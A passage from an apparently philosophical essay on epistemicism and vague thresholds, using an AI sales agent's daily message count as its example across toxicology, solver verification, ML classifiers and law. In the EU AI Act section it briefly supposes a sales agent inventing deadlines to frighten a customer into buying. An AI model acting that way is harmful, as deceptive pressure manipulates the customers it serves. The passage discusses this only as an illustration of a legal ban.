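OIML treats tolerance limits as fixed constants. It acknowledges that the limits may be uncertain in food safety and environmental protection, because the consequences of getting them wrong are hard to assess. OIML sets this uncertainty aside as unrelated to measurement, but toxicologists have to deal with it directly.

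### Reference doses in toxicology

Regulators want to know how much of a chemical a person can take in every day for a lifetime without ill effects. For most chemicals they have only animal experiments. They start from a point of departure, often the highest dose in an experiment that had no significant adverse effect, and divide it by uncertainty factors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the result a reference dose, and EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains the method. In the simplest case,

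reference dose = point of departure / (10 × 10).

The first factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose is 0.05. The EPA paper adds another factor of ten if the experiment was too short, and another if even the lowest dose had an adverse effect. Large totals are common. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* counts 46 limits in official Japanese assessments, and its figures show that 21 of them used a total factor of 1,000.

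Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954. EPA concedes that the original choice seems "rather arbitrary". Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013) trace its later history in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. In 1957 an international committee on food additives endorsed the same number as an allowance for differences between species, human illness, errors in estimating what people eat, and additives that strengthen one another's effects. By the early 1980s regulators had kept the number but reinterpreted it as ten times ten, and they no longer expected it to cover mixtures.

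In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten in the hundredfold safety factor into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a chemical and one for how strongly the tissues react. His limited data would have supported a factor of ten for species differences in absorption and removal alone. He chose smaller values that kept the total at a hundred, so that adopting them "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

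Later data give the factors of ten some support but show that they are not worst-case values. Martin and colleagues report a comparison of 61 cancer drugs. For 37% of them, the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the highest dose patients could tolerate. With dogs, the figure was 3%. These drugs are not typical chemicals, and the patients were seriously ill. In another analysis of 490 lethality tests on rats, a factor of ten for differences between individuals would have been too small for about 8% of the chemicals. Martin and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the usual limits achieve the protection regulators generally want, roughly one extra case in 100,000 to one in a million.

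The European Food Safety Authority still uses the factor of 100. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, recommend it when there are no data on the specific chemical, and replace parts of it when there are. They think its scientific basis needs to be reviewed, but they ask for an international expert group to do this because the factor is used worldwide.

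Bennekou and colleagues are more willing to change the factor for short experiments, which EPA's 1993 paper set at ten. They recommend a factor of two for going from a study of about 90 days to a lifetime, if the shorter study is reliable and the chemical does not build up in the body. In the comparisons they review, the doses that animals tolerated in the shorter studies were on average only about one to two and a half times those in the longer ones. Part of this difference arose because older rats are heavier and so get less of the chemical per kilogram of body weight from the same feed.

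So later studies can support or undermine a factor that began as a guess. This is the main way it differs from a margin around *c*, which no later study could test.

The toxicologists' allowance for differences between people does apply to the message example, which has so far had only one customer. Suppose trials show that a typical customer sleeps normally with up to 24 messages a day, and that the lightest sleepers wake up at a third of the number that disturbs a typical one. Dividing 24 by three gives a limit of 8. This factor of three allows for a difference that the company can measure, and it is justified whatever "harmful" means. The company would have no similar basis for adding a second factor to cover doubt about what the word means.

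### Whether "adverse effect" is vague

A toxicologist also has to decide which effects count. A chemical's effects on an animal can range from death to slight biochemical changes, such as an increase in certain liver enzymes. EPA distinguishes observable effects from adverse ones and notes that as scientists learn which small changes lead to illness, it becomes less clear which effect to choose. An experiment can show that enzymes rise by 5% at one dose and 20% at another. If everybody agrees on those figures, how the animals felt and how long they lived, but still cannot say whether a 10% rise is adverse, then that rise is a borderline case, like the man who is 180 centimetres tall.

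"Adverse" therefore does seem vague, though much of the uncertainty about which effects are adverse is empirical and doesn't concern the word's meaning. For example, toxicologists may not know whether a small rise in enzymes will cause liver disease twenty years later.

The traditional definition of an acceptable daily intake contains another vague phrase, "without appreciable risk". Martin and colleagues point out that no regulation gives it a binding number. Newer methods replace both "adverse" and "appreciable" with numbers. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* applies one of these methods to HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical. The method defines the reference dose as the dose at which a chosen share of the population, such as 1%, would have an effect of a chosen size, such as 10% extra risk. Experiments can provide evidence about that dose, though uncertain evidence,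 because its definition contains neither vague word. Someone still has to choose the percentages, so the vagueness now affects that choice.

There may also be no safe dose. EPA's method assumes that each person has a threshold below which a chemical has no effect, and protects the population by keeping exposure below the lowest threshold. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* objects that thresholds vary so widely that some people may react even to very low doses. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* therefore recommends assuming some risk at every dose unless data show otherwise. If that is right, dividing by a hundred makes harm rarer but does not rule it out.

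This does not count against the existence of *c*, because evidence about how bodies respond could settle whether a chemical has a threshold, but not whether "harmful" has a cutoff. EPA describes its own limits as "soft" estimates whose uncertainty can span a factor of ten, and says that most toxicologists reject a strict line between acceptable and unacceptable doses.

### Solvers that allow a small error

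Software verification can need some tolerance because of the calculation itself. To check that a machine is safe, engineers often write a formula that describes an unsafe run and use a program called a solver to find out whether any values of the variables satisfy it. If none do, the machine is safe. But when formulas include functions such as the sine, no program can decide all of them correctly. Solvers that use rounded numbers are fast, but rounding can produce wrong answers.

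Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, propose asking for slightly less. The user picks a small positive number δ, and the solver gives one of two answers:

- *unsat*: nothing satisfies the formula.
- *δ-sat*: something satisfies a weakened formula, in which every equation may be off by up to δ.

For instance, the weakened form of *x* = 0 is |*x*| ≤ δ. If both answers are true, the solver may give either. Gao and colleagues prove that a program can always give a true answer when the variables have bounded ranges and the functions are computable to any precision.

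A single equation, *f*(*x*) = 0 with *x* from 0 to 1, shows the idea of the proof. The procedure uses a grid so fine that *f* changes by less than δ/4 between any point and the nearest grid point, and it calculates *f* at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If *f* were exactly 0 somewhere, the value calculated at the nearest grid point would be within 3δ/8 of 0. So if every calculated value is more than δ/2 from 0, the equation has no solution and the answer is *unsat*. Otherwise, some calculated value is within δ/2 of 0, so the true value at that point is within 5δ/8 of 0, which is less than δ, and the answer is *δ-sat*.

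Suppose the sales company has a model that predicts how many minutes of sleep a customer loses from when the messages arrive. The company wants to prove that she never loses 20 minutes or more, and sets δ at 0.1. If the worst predicted loss is 19.5 minutes, the solver must return *unsat*. If it is 20 or more, the solver must return *δ-sat*. If it is 19.95, either result is correct. The solver can therefore give a false alarm for a schedule just under the limit, but it never passes one at or over the limit.

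The model could be a neural network, since the theorem of Gao and colleagues covers functions including addition, multiplication, maximum and the exponential, and common networks consist of such operations. The theorem guarantees an answer about what the network computes, but not that the answer will come quickly or that the network is right about sleep. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), the solver dReal, which uses this method, also produces proofs that a separate program can check. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to design problems, such as finding a controller setting that works under all conditions in a given range.

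δ determines how close to the line a limit must be for a false alarm to occur, but it does not guarantee a safety margin. Gao and colleagues encourage reading it as one when they say that a system can hardly count as safe in practice if a tiny disturbance would make it unsafe, and δ does closely resemble the margin-for-error principle. If "harmful" means at least 31 messages, weakening the formula by 5 turns it into "at least 26", and only a limit of 25 or less passes the weakened test. But the solver does not have to apply the weakened test. It may approve a limit of 28, because 28 is below 31 and *unsat* is then a true answer. A company that wants a gap of five messages has to write 26 into the formula itself.

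A user who suspects a false alarm can also choose a smaller δ and run the solver again. This works because the 20 minutes are part of the formula and only the calculation was approximate. For *c*, nobody has a number to put into the formula.

### How far a run stays from breaking its rule

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time, gives each run a robustness value that measures by how much the run obeys or breaks a rule. For the rule that the count *n* never exceeds 25, the value at each moment is 25 − *n*, and the run's value is the smallest of these. A day on which the count peaks at 23 has a robustness of 2, and a day on which it peaks at 28 has a robustness of −3.

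The robustness of a more complicated rule is calculated from the values of its parts. "Always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Rules can also include time limits, such as requiring the agent to stop within ten minutes of a customer's request. If the robustness of the rule about 25 messages is 2, the count could have been one higher at every moment without breaking the rule.

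This is useful for learned systems, because an engineer can calculate the value from a system's behaviour without understanding the network that produced it. A search program can look for situations that push the value below zero, and a training program can reward a controller for raising it. But a higher value is not always better. The agent gets the highest possible score, 25, by sending nothing all day, so the company would need another rule to make it useful. Comparing different quantities is also awkward, because the result depends on the units. A run that stays two messages inside one limit and fifteen minutes inside another gets a combined value of 2, but it would get a different value if time were measured in hours.

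Robustness measures the distance to the written limit, and the distance to *c* stays unknown. Still, the company could publish the highest count for each day, so that people could judge the day by their own view of where harm starts instead of the company's limit of 25. If the peak was 23, someone who thinks harm starts at 24 would find the day acceptable, and someone who thinks it starts at 20 would not.

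### Comparison with a cutoff that no experiment can locate

| Practice | What is uncertain | What sets the width | What could show that the width is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band | The true size of a part | The instrument's error and the accepted risk | A better instrument |
| Reference dose | The dose at which people suffer a given effect | Custom, partly supported by data | Studies of more species and people |
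| Delta-complete solver | The exact result of a calculation | The user's choice of δ | A second run with a smaller δ |
| Distance from a written limit | How far a disturbance could push the system | Measured or assumed disturbances | A larger disturbance |
| Margin around *c* | Where "harmful" begins | How easily the word could have meant something else | Nothing, if epistemicism is true |

The last row also differs from the others in what the margin protects people from. Engineers keep a margin in the other rows because a gust of wind can push a drone into a wall, and a chemical that is harmless to most people can make a sensitive child ill. The margin in the last row guards against a possible difference in what "harmful" means, which would not change what happens to anyone. If people had used the word a little more strictly, so that it applied from 26 messages, a customer who received 28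 would have slept no better or worse than she does now.

An epistemicist can answer that the danger is that we have already crossed the line. That is a good reason for caution, closer to the toxicologist's than to the drone engineer's. But it supports a margin whose width depends on the odds and the stakes, as in the expected-value calculation, not on how easily the word's meaning could have changed.

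The company could use all these methods if it replaced "harmful" with something measurable, such as losing 20 minutes of sleep. It could then add a guard band for errors in its sleep data, divide the limit by a factor for light sleepers, and have a solver check the schedule. Evidence would support the size of each margin, and new data could correct it, but the company would still have to choose the 20-minute limit itself.

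## Whether machine learning could find the hidden boundary

If epistemicism is true, no study of sleep or stress can reveal that harm begins at 31 messages a day, because the cutoff also depends on how people use the word "harmful". But companies now hold vast records of what people write and say, and machine learning can find patterns in more data than any person could read. Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, argue that we could use these records and methods to find hidden boundaries.

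### Four obstacles to knowing the cutoff

Kerr and Scharp take Williamson to mean that finding a vague word's boundary is beyond human abilities, in the way that travelling to another solar system is. Things that are impossible in this sense can become possible. Leibniz could not have used Microsoft Word, for example. They find four obstacles in Williamson's 1994 book:

1. Nobody knows how everyone uses the word. Williamson thinks that very many uses help to fix its meaning, and no speaker can survey them all.
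2. Usage could easily have been slightly different, and the boundary would then have been somewhere else.
3. Nobody knows how usage determines a meaning, so even someone with all the facts about usage could not work out the boundary.
4. Usage contains mistakes. Some people look thinner than they are, so speakers call them thin when they are not, and we have no good way of separating such mistakes from correct uses.

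Kerr and Scharp use linguistics to answer the last three. Linguists test their theories of meaning mainly against speakers' judgements about which sentences follow from others, contradict each other or mean the same, rather than against every use of a word. Donald Davidson's theory of action sentences, for instance, became famous partly because it explains why "He buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" implies "He buttered the bread in the kitchen".

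If only such central patterns matter, linguists already have a good idea of how usage determines meaning. Mistakes no longer matter, because people who mistake some windows for doors still reason correctly about windows. Meanings also become much more stable. For "break" to mean something else, speakers might have to accept "Heather broke the window" while denying that the window broke, and a few different opinions about borderline cases would not lead them to do that. Vague words would then mean the same in all the close cases, and the margin-for-error principle would not stop us from knowing their boundaries.

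That leaves the lack of data, which Kerr and Scharp think is disappearing as companies record more of what people do online. They do not claim that anyone has found a boundary yet, but they think epistemicism is false if technology could make even one word slightly less vague.

The appeal to linguistics has a gap, however. Speakers agree that if 30 messages are harmful, so are 31, and that no number of messages is both harmful and harmless. These judgements are correct wherever the cutoff is, so we cannot use them to tell whether it is 25 or 35. Kerr and Scharp reply to a similar objection that linguists' theories assign each word a definite set of things it applies to. But linguists can assume that "harmful" applies to a definite set of message counts without determining which set. Kerr and Scharp also include patterns of classification among the facts that fix meaning. Those patterns could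 help to locate the cutoff, but if they help to fix it, a slightly different pattern could have put it elsewhere, which is the second obstacle again.

### The Ultimate Dictionary and the orchid

Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary. You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve. The app takes account of the lighting and your conversation, and answers that the wall is lavender. The app might be a program that answers questions in ordinary language, a huge collection of classifiers, or a program that works out theories of meaning from linguistic data, as existing programs have inferred laws of motion from the positions and speeds of objects.

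They point out that a classifier which detects cats in photos also sorts photos by whether the phrase "photo with a cat" applies to them. If people are right 90% of the time and the classifier is right 95% of the time, we can learn from the classifier. In 2022 they thought something like the Ultimate Dictionary was likely soon. Today anyone can photograph a wall and ask a language model whether it is mauve, but it is still disputed whether the answer gives us knowledge in a borderline case.

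Their other example is a plant that is in fact an orchid. Experts know its genetics and biochemistry, but they cannot classify it because they do not know enough about how people use the word "orchid". A program trained on experts' classifications then labels it an orchid. According to Kerr and Scharp, people now know that it is one, and the word "orchid" has become less vague. They contrast this with a plant that experts cannot classify because they have not tested its genes. When the experts test them, they learn something about the plant, but the word remains as vague as before.

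An epistemicist might object that if a botanist had labelled one plant differently, the program would have drawn a different line, and "orchid" would have applied to slightly different plants. Kerr and Scharp reply that the botanist would have made a mistake and the program would have copied it, and that only a very different science of botany could have changed what "orchid" means.

This is plausible for orchids, because a plant's ancestry can make a botanist's classification right or wrong. Nothing similar separates 30 messages from 31. If most customers changed their minds about 31 messages, they might be making a mistake or changing the meaning of "harmful", and it is hard to say which. The reply also creates a problem for the original example, because if the program copies botanists' mistakes, nobody could tell whether its label for a plant that no botanist can classify results from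 one of those mistakes.

Technological epistemicism, as Kerr and Scharp call it, is the view that vagueness is ignorance of exact boundaries and that better data and methods can reduce this ignorance. In its full form, it predicts that we, or other intelligent beings like us, will eventually eliminate every borderline case. Kerr and Scharp do not know whether this is true, but they find it more plausible that there are several kinds of vagueness. Some borderline cases of "red" may be due to ignorance, others to gaps in our usage, and others to indeterminacy in the world. Technology could remove only the first kind. A committed epistemicist could instead keep defining vagueness as unavoidable ignorance and say that machine learning is bringing vagueness to an end.

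People would also have to believe the app to gain knowledge from it, and Kerr and Scharp expect them to want reasons. A method called SHAP estimates how much each feature of an item, such as the colour of a plant's flowers, contributed to a classifier's output. Applied to the sales company's classifier, it might show that the late hour of the messages raised the score more than their number did. That would explain the score but would not show that the classifier had put the line in the right place.

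### What an epistemicist can reply

Williamson anticipated part of this argument. He says that even if meaning depends entirely on use, "there is no algorithm for calculating the former from the latter". He also denies that the boundary must fall where speakers stop being unanimous or where the majority changes sides. A complete record of which numbers of messages each speaker calls harmful would therefore not reveal *c* without a rule for deriving the cutoff from the record. Kerr and Scharp fairly complain that he never argues that such a rule can't be found, but they have not found one either.

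Williamson also sees no special reason to deny that a being with unimaginably greater powers could know who is thin. An epistemicist can therefore accept that some future machine might know *c*. She only has to deny that a classifier becomes such a machine by learning from our labels.

A model trained on everybody's usage has one advantage over people, whose opinions do not follow usage closely enough to meet the requirement of metalinguistic safety. If usage had been different, the model would have been different too. If the line it draws for "harmful" always moved exactly as far as the true cutoff, its answers would meet the requirement. But a model could follow usage closely and still be wrong. For example, it could always put its line where half of all speakers say "harmful". That line would move whenever usage did, but on Williamson's view it might never be at the cutoff.

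Developers could not check which kind of model they had, because they measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its output with labels people supplied. Suppose again that competent speakers agree that up to 14 messages are harmless and that 51 or more are harmful, but cannot tell whether any given number in between is harmful. A classifier that puts the first harmful number anywhere from 15 to 51 matches all the agreed labels. So 37 classifiers would score 100%, and only one would have the cutoff at 31.

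The company could make its annotators label the middle counts too, and train the classifier on the majority's answers. If most annotators call 28 or more messages harmful, a classifier with its line at 28 will score 100% against those labels but be wrong about 28, 29 and 30 messages. The cat classifier does not have this problem, since someone can usually settle a doubtful photo by asking the person who took it.

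### Whether preference learning assumes a hidden boundary

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect epistemicism with preference learning, a method in AI safety. A program observes what people choose and infers a reward function, a mathematical measure of what they value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them ultimately from human behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues think that such research assumes that an exact description of our values already exists or that machines can discover it, just as epistemicists assume that there is an exact cutoff.

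The comparison is partly right. A program that starts with many possible reward functions and narrows them down treats one of them as correct. But its developers need not believe that one is. They may use the mathematics because it produces helpful machines, just as Mosdell's practical reasoner treats "bald" as having a sharp boundary in order to reach a decision.

Dobbe and colleagues also say epistemicism implies that more information may help reveal the boundary. Williamson denies that it would help us, even if we knew everything about how people use the word. The position Dobbe and colleagues describe is closer to technological epistemicism.

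They also attribute to epistemicists the belief that whenever two options are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. Bivalence does not imply this. In Ruth Chang's choice between an arts charity and a charity for the homeless, bivalence requires each of the statements "the first is better", "the second is better" and "they are equally good" to be true or false, but all three could be false.

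Preferences are also different from harm. If a customer mutes the sales agent every day after twelve messages, a program can learn that she will put up with at most twelve. But people dislike many things that do them no harm, and a compulsive shopper may welcome messages that ruin her. A program could predict every customer's choices perfectly without providing any evidence about *c*.

Dobbe and colleagues also doubt preference learning because people's behaviour may reveal too little about what they value, and collecting more behavioural data may require surveillance. They think some standards do not exist until the people affected have argued about them, so they want developers to seek out dissent. If this is true of harm, a program cannot find the boundary in past behaviour because the boundary does not exist yet.

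### Whether equally accurate models agree

The 37 classifiers are invented, but similarly accurate models do disagree in practice. Researchers call a set of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun that the predictions of such models vary most near decision boundaries. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, across several medical tasks, models with statistically indistinguishable performance could give conflicting predictions for the same patient. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), two models can disagree like this even when trained on the same dataset, because training is partly random.

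This is a problem for the Ultimate Dictionary. If the company could easily have trained an equally accurate model that drew the line elsewhere, then a correct belief about *c* based on its actual model would be correct by luck. The ordinary margin-for-error principle would then rule out knowledge, whether or not the word's meaning could easily have changed.

Some disagreement can be reduced. In the medical tasks, models with higher capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement in predicting reoffending may be far less severe than worst-case calculations suggest, since many different models can still make mostly the same predictions. Researchers can also deliberately make models agree. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) studies a procedure by Roth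 and Tolbert that adjusts two conflicting predictors until they approximately agree on almost all cases, without making either less accurate.

Doctors can often find out later whether a patient was ill, and courts can record who reoffended. Models can therefore become more accurate about difficult cases, which would tend to make their predictions converge. But nothing that happens later will show whether 30 messages were harmful.

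Hate speech is a closer comparison, because its boundary is vague too. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems. They built most of the sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with hostile phrases. The average hate score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective to 0.943 for a system from Mistral. For hostile sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 to 0.943. The systems were not equally accurate, and different scores don't necessarily mean different boundaries, because systems with different thresholds could still label the same sentences as hateful. Still, a company that wanted to know where hate speech begins would get very different impressions from different suppliers.

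### How language models judge borderline cases

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four language models whether a fixed procedure could check each of 832 conditions or whether checking it needed judgement. The conditions included 231 from the EU's AI Act and financial guidance, and 73 from rules for AI agents. For example, code can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, and between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text.

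Individual models were also inconsistent. When Rhodes reworded borderline conditions without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of them and GPT-4o for 44%, compared with 5% and 7% of the control conditions. More detailed instructions with worked examples increased agreement, but accuracy was 57.7% with them and 88.8% without. These accuracy figures are uncertain because a language model had supplied the reference labels for the real rules.

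Rhodes denies that the models' answers reflected sensible doubt about hard cases, partly because the answers were confident. That is weak evidence, since the instructions did not allow hedged answers. The effect of rewording is stronger evidence, because a model that had found a real boundary would not move it when someone reworded the question.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) offer a more charitable explanation of such disagreement in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all doctoral students, took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and classified them under the same written rules as 13 language models and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed with one another mostly about texts that the students also disagreed about. Clarifying one unclear set of rules increased agreement among the people and between people and models. The researchers conclude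 that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that some texts have no single correct label. An epistemicist can accept the findings but reject the last conclusion, because people would also disagree about borderline texts if each had a correct label that nobody could know.

Other researchers have asked models to turn vague words into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested eleven expressions of probability. The models' average answers were close to those of people, except for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested ten words for intensity on a single model and has no human answers for comparison yet. Matching people's average answer shows that a model has learned typical usage, but the surveys about "tall" showed that an average is not a cutoff.

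It is less clear how well models capture disagreement among speakers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compares models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of words with those of 1,346 people, who considered 138 cases and could answer "can't decide". It argues that training on large amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), eight models and 72 people rated 270 situations involving 15 emotions on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was. The models separated the emotions more sharply than people did and gave more uniform ratings within each emotion. Models from different companies also resembled one another more than groups of people did.

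If this holds for "harmful" too, a dictionary built from language models would understate the variation in usage that is supposed to help fix *c*. Users might not notice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model has to decide a borderline case, it makes a value judgement that seems to follow from the written rules. Similarly, the imaginary app calls the wall lavender without indicating that the case was close.

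### What agreement between models would show

If a hundred models all put the first harmful number at 31, they could still be wrong, because models often agree on wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

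In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Researchers could detect these shared errors because they had the correct answers, but nobody has the correct answer for *c*.

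Models can also give the same answer because of how they learn. A support vector machine, a common kind of classifier, draws its line halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes. If its only training examples are 14 messages, labeled harmless, and 51 messages, labeled harmful, it puts the line at 32.5, so 33 is the first number it classifies as harmful. A thousand such machines trained on these examples would all wrongly classify 31 and 32 messages as harmless.

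Agreement between the models would be better evidence if they had different designs, learned from separate groups of speakers, and did not simply find the midpoint or the majority's view. Such agreement would weaken Wright's objection that nothing in our usage seems able to select an exact point. But it would not show that "harmful" becomes true at that point. A supervaluationist could say that the models had found the centre of the range of acceptable meanings.

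Disagreement among models would be compatible with epistemicism, because models that learn from people who do not know the cutoff may well give different answers. Supervaluationists would also expect disagreement, since they think usage leaves many cutoffs acceptable. Disagreement would count more strongly against technological epistemicism if it persisted as models received more and better data about usage. If the range of 37 possible cutoffs never narrowed, we would have little reason to think that data could remove our ignorance of *c*.

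The sales company could still use disagreement between models to find borderline cases. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using such disagreement to decide which texts people should review. If models disagreed about every count from 22 to 38, the company would have some evidence that people find those counts hard to judge. But it could not assume that the counts outside that range were clear. When all four of Rhodes's models agreed that code could check a rule for an AI agent, they were wrong 17% of the time.

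## Boundaries fixed by decision, in law and in safety classifiers

People can create a sharp boundary by decision, without discovering one that already exists. When a parliament sets the voting age at eighteen, the right to vote begins there because the members voted for that number, not because citizens suddenly become fit to vote on that birthday. The choice may be wise or unwise, but it would be odd to call it a mistake about where the right to vote had begun all along.

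The sales company could draw a line in the same way by defining a new word, "overmessaging", as sending a customer more than 35 messages in a day. The definition gives the word an exact boundary, and anyone can check a day's records against it. Every theory of vagueness allows this, but they disagree about how the new word relates to "harmful". For an epistemicist, "harmful" keeps its cutoff of 31 whatever the company defines, so an agent that never overmessages can still harm customers by sending them 31 to 35 messages in a day. Someone who thinks usage leaves the cutoff open between 26 and 36 can accept the definition as one reasonable way of making "harmful" more precise.

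If the company instead used "harmful" as its new term, a customer who read "our agent never sends a harmful number of messages" in the ordinary sense would believe something false.

Courts have more power over words than companies do, because court rulings bind other people. Lawmakers often choose vague words knowing that judges will have to decide the hard cases. The philosopher Scott Soames thinks epistemicists cannot explain why leaving hard cases to judges in this way is a good idea.

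### Soames on leaving hard cases to judges

Soames's argument in *Vagueness and the Law* uses an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, an ordinance that bans vehicles from a park. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, sets out the argument and replies to it. Two imaginary towns have the same ordinance. One passed it because cars and motorcycles were polluting the park, and the other because crowded paths were causing accidents. In each town, a judge has to decide whether the ban covers skateboards.

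On Soames's own theory, the rules of English make cars vehicles and leave skateboards undecided, so speakers may count them either way. He assumes that a judge must follow the existing law where it settles a case, and must otherwise do what best serves the law's purpose. Since the law does not settle whether skateboards are vehicles, the judge can allow them in the first town, where they pollute nothing, and ban them in the second, where they add to the crowding. The lawmakers may have disagreed about skateboards or known too little about them, so they benefit from using a vague word that leaves the decision to someone who can look at the facts.

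If epistemicism is true, a skateboard either is or is not a vehicle, so the ordinance already either covers it or doesn't. The judge's first duty is then to give the verdict the law most probably requires. Soames thinks skateboards are probably vehicles, because they are more like the things we know to be vehicles than the things we know not to be. An epistemicist judge would therefore have to ban them in both towns, even though banning them does nothing about pollution. Lawmakers would have no reason to expect later judges to serve the law's purpose.

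### Silk's reply

Silk answers that a law's purpose may be evidence of what its words mean. Epistemicists say that usage fixes the cutoff, and usage includes what speakers are trying to achieve. One council's wish to reduce crowding may help make skateboards count as vehicles in its ordinance, while another council's wish to reduce pollution may help exclude them. A judge who considers the purpose is then still trying to find out what the law already requires, and she can reach different verdicts in the two towns.

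This works only if "vehicle" can mean something slightly different in each ordinance. One council's reasons are a tiny part of how English speakers use the word, so they could hardly change its general meaning. But a word in a legal text plausibly takes some of its meaning from that text. If so, "harmful" might have one cutoff in a policy meant to protect customers' sleep and another in a policy meant to stop them overspending, and a company that studied only everyday English would be looking for the wrong cutoff.

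Silk also describes a way for epistemicists to accept that judges sometimes have a free choice. It treats a language as something perfectly precise, so that a change in any cutoff gives us a different language. The model has three parts:

1. There is a fact about which precise language people are speaking, and nobody can know it.
2. In a borderline case, the law allows a judge to proceed as if people were speaking any of the languages that fit the case equally well.
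3. Her ruling makes it true that people now speak the language she picked.

Suppose a law bans sending a harmful number of messages, and the cutoff is 31. A judge then rules that 30 messages are harmful. The sentence "30 messages are harmful" was false before the ruling but is true after it, because the ruling changed the meaning of "harmful" so that the cutoff is now 30 or lower.

It does not follow that 30 messages used to be harmless and have become harmful. Silk compares this kind of change in meaning to calling tails "legs". If we did that, "horses have one leg" would be true, but horses would still have four legs. In the new language, "30 messages were harmless yesterday and are harmful today" is false, because "harmful" in its new sense applies to yesterday's messages as well.

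Under this model, if the company sent a customer 30 messages the day before the ruling, people can now truly say that she received a harmful number. But a lawyer who told the company that day that 30 messages were harmless also spoke truly. Whether the company owes her compensation depends on how the law treats conduct that came before a ruling, which no theory of vagueness can settle.

Part 2 is a claim about law, and an epistemicist can reject it. Under it, a judge may rule against what the law, as written in the old language, required, as long as nobody could have known. Some would defend this by saying that a fact nobody can know cannot give a judge a reason to decide one way. But Asgeirsson argues in *A Puzzle About Vagueness, Reasons, and Judicial Discretion* that, given some plausible assumptions about law and language, the claim that officials may decide either way when it is indeterminate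 whether the law applies is inconsistent with the claim that all reasons for action are knowable.

Silk offers the model to show that epistemicism and judicial freedom are compatible, so it does not have to describe any real legal system. He also shows that the reverse combination is possible. Someone who thinks that context fixes the boundaries of vague words can hold that legal contexts always fix them exactly, and that judges have no free choice. He argues that borderline cases threaten public trust in the courts whichever theory is true, because the rulings will look arbitrary.

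Soames's argument therefore does not refute epistemicism, but it does show a difference between two kinds of rule. If a law bans "harmful" numbers of messages, an epistemicist thinks that a regulator who reads this as "more than 35" has misread it. If the law itself says "more than 35", the regulator cannot misread the threshold, though the lawmakers may have chosen a bad one.

### A vague phrase in the EU AI Act

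Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A sales agent that invented deadlines to frighten a customer into buying might break this rule if the harm were significant, but sending her 31 honest messages would not.

The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, call for a case-by-case assessment of factors including how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Death, injury and the destruction of property are significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort are not. Short-lived effects that people recover from may not be significant either, unless they happen often.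 Losing an hour's sleep once because of the agent would probably not count, and losing an hour every night for a year might, but the guidelines don't specify how many nights would be enough.

The guidelines also support both sides in borderline cases. A company could cite the passage saying that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its customer could cite another passage, which says that the Act's aim of a high level of protection calls for a comprehensive approach to judging whether harm is significant, one that includes indirect effects.

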